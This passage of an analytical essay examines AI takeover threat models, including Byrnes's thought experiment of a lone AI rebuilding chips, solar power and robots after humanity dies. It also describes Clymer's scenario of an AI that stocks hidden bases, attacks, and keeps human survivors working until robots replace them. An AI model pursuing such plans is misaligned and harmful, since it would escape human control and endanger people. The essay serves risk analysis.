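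Byrnes answered with a thought experiment in which every human dies at once, leaving one AI as clever as the mathematician John von Neumann. The AI runs on a single chip connected to a solar panel, and it controls two robots. The robots collect more chips and panels from houses and data centres, and build more robots from scrap. Each new chip runs another copy of the AI. Solar panels can work for 30 years and chips reportedly last for decades, so Byrnes asked what would break within weeks or months.

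The reader said that the power grid would collapse within days and leave the AI without electricity in two weeks at most. Byrnes replied that he had included solar panels for this reason, and that a good electrical engineer could use car batteries and ordinary parts to connect one to a chip. The reader admitted that he had missed this detail and agreed that, given the solar panels, the AI could rebuild supply chains from scratch, though painfully and slowly.

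Byrnes won this part of the argument, but his case depends heavily on his assumptions, including that a single chip can run an AI as capable as a brilliant human. The H100, a widely used AI chip, draws up to 700 watts, while a 400-watt solar panel might average about 70 watts over day and night. One chip would therefore need about ten panels, plus batteries for the night, which a couple of robots might manage. An AI that needed 100,000 such chips would require a million panels and fast connections between the chips, and it would be in serious trouble when the grid failed. The reader expected the first very powerful AIs to be closer to the 100,000-chip case, while Byrnes expects later ones to be far more efficient.

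The robots also have to multiply faster than they wear out. Roughly,

*successors per robot = working life ÷ time to build one robot*

and the population grows only if the result is greater than one. If a robot lasts two years and can build another in three months, it leaves eight successors. If it lasts three months and needs a year to build another, the population soon dies out. Byrnes notes that students have built clumsy robots for $20,000 that can vacuum, make coffee and cook, and that engineers can make good mechanical hands from common parts. But cooking a meal is much easier than building a motor, and nobody has shown that today's robots could build and repair one another from scrap.

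Even successful growth might be slow. Going from two robots to about two million takes 20 doublings, or 20 years if the population doubles every year. That would be soon enough to replace the original solar panels before they failed. If each doubling took two years, the growth would take 40 years, and many of the panels would fail before then.

Chips are the hardest part to replace. Byrnes thinks the AI could make them with a far simpler supply chain than today's, which companies designed for low cost rather than simplicity. It could draw circuits with electron beams. The machines for this are much easier to build than the most advanced ones in current factories but also much slower, so the AI could fill warehouses a kilometre across with millions of them. This seems possible in principle, but each machine would still need precise parts and pure materials from somewhere. Byrnes grants that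 this would take a long time, and his argument relies on the AI having "all the time in the world".

The AI would have that time only if nobody was left to fight it. Byrnes used the case of everyone dying at once to find out where he and the reader disagreed, and didn't claim it would happen. Survivors could smash panels and hunt down robots, and in the early years losing a few machines might be fatal to the AI. Clymer's AI avoids depending on two robots by stocking hidden bases with batteries, chips and machinery before it attacks. It then recruits survivors to work there, and robots don't outnumber its human workers until 2031, about five years later. An AI that could choose would have good reason to leave people alive and working in power stations and chip factories until machines could run them, even if that took many years.
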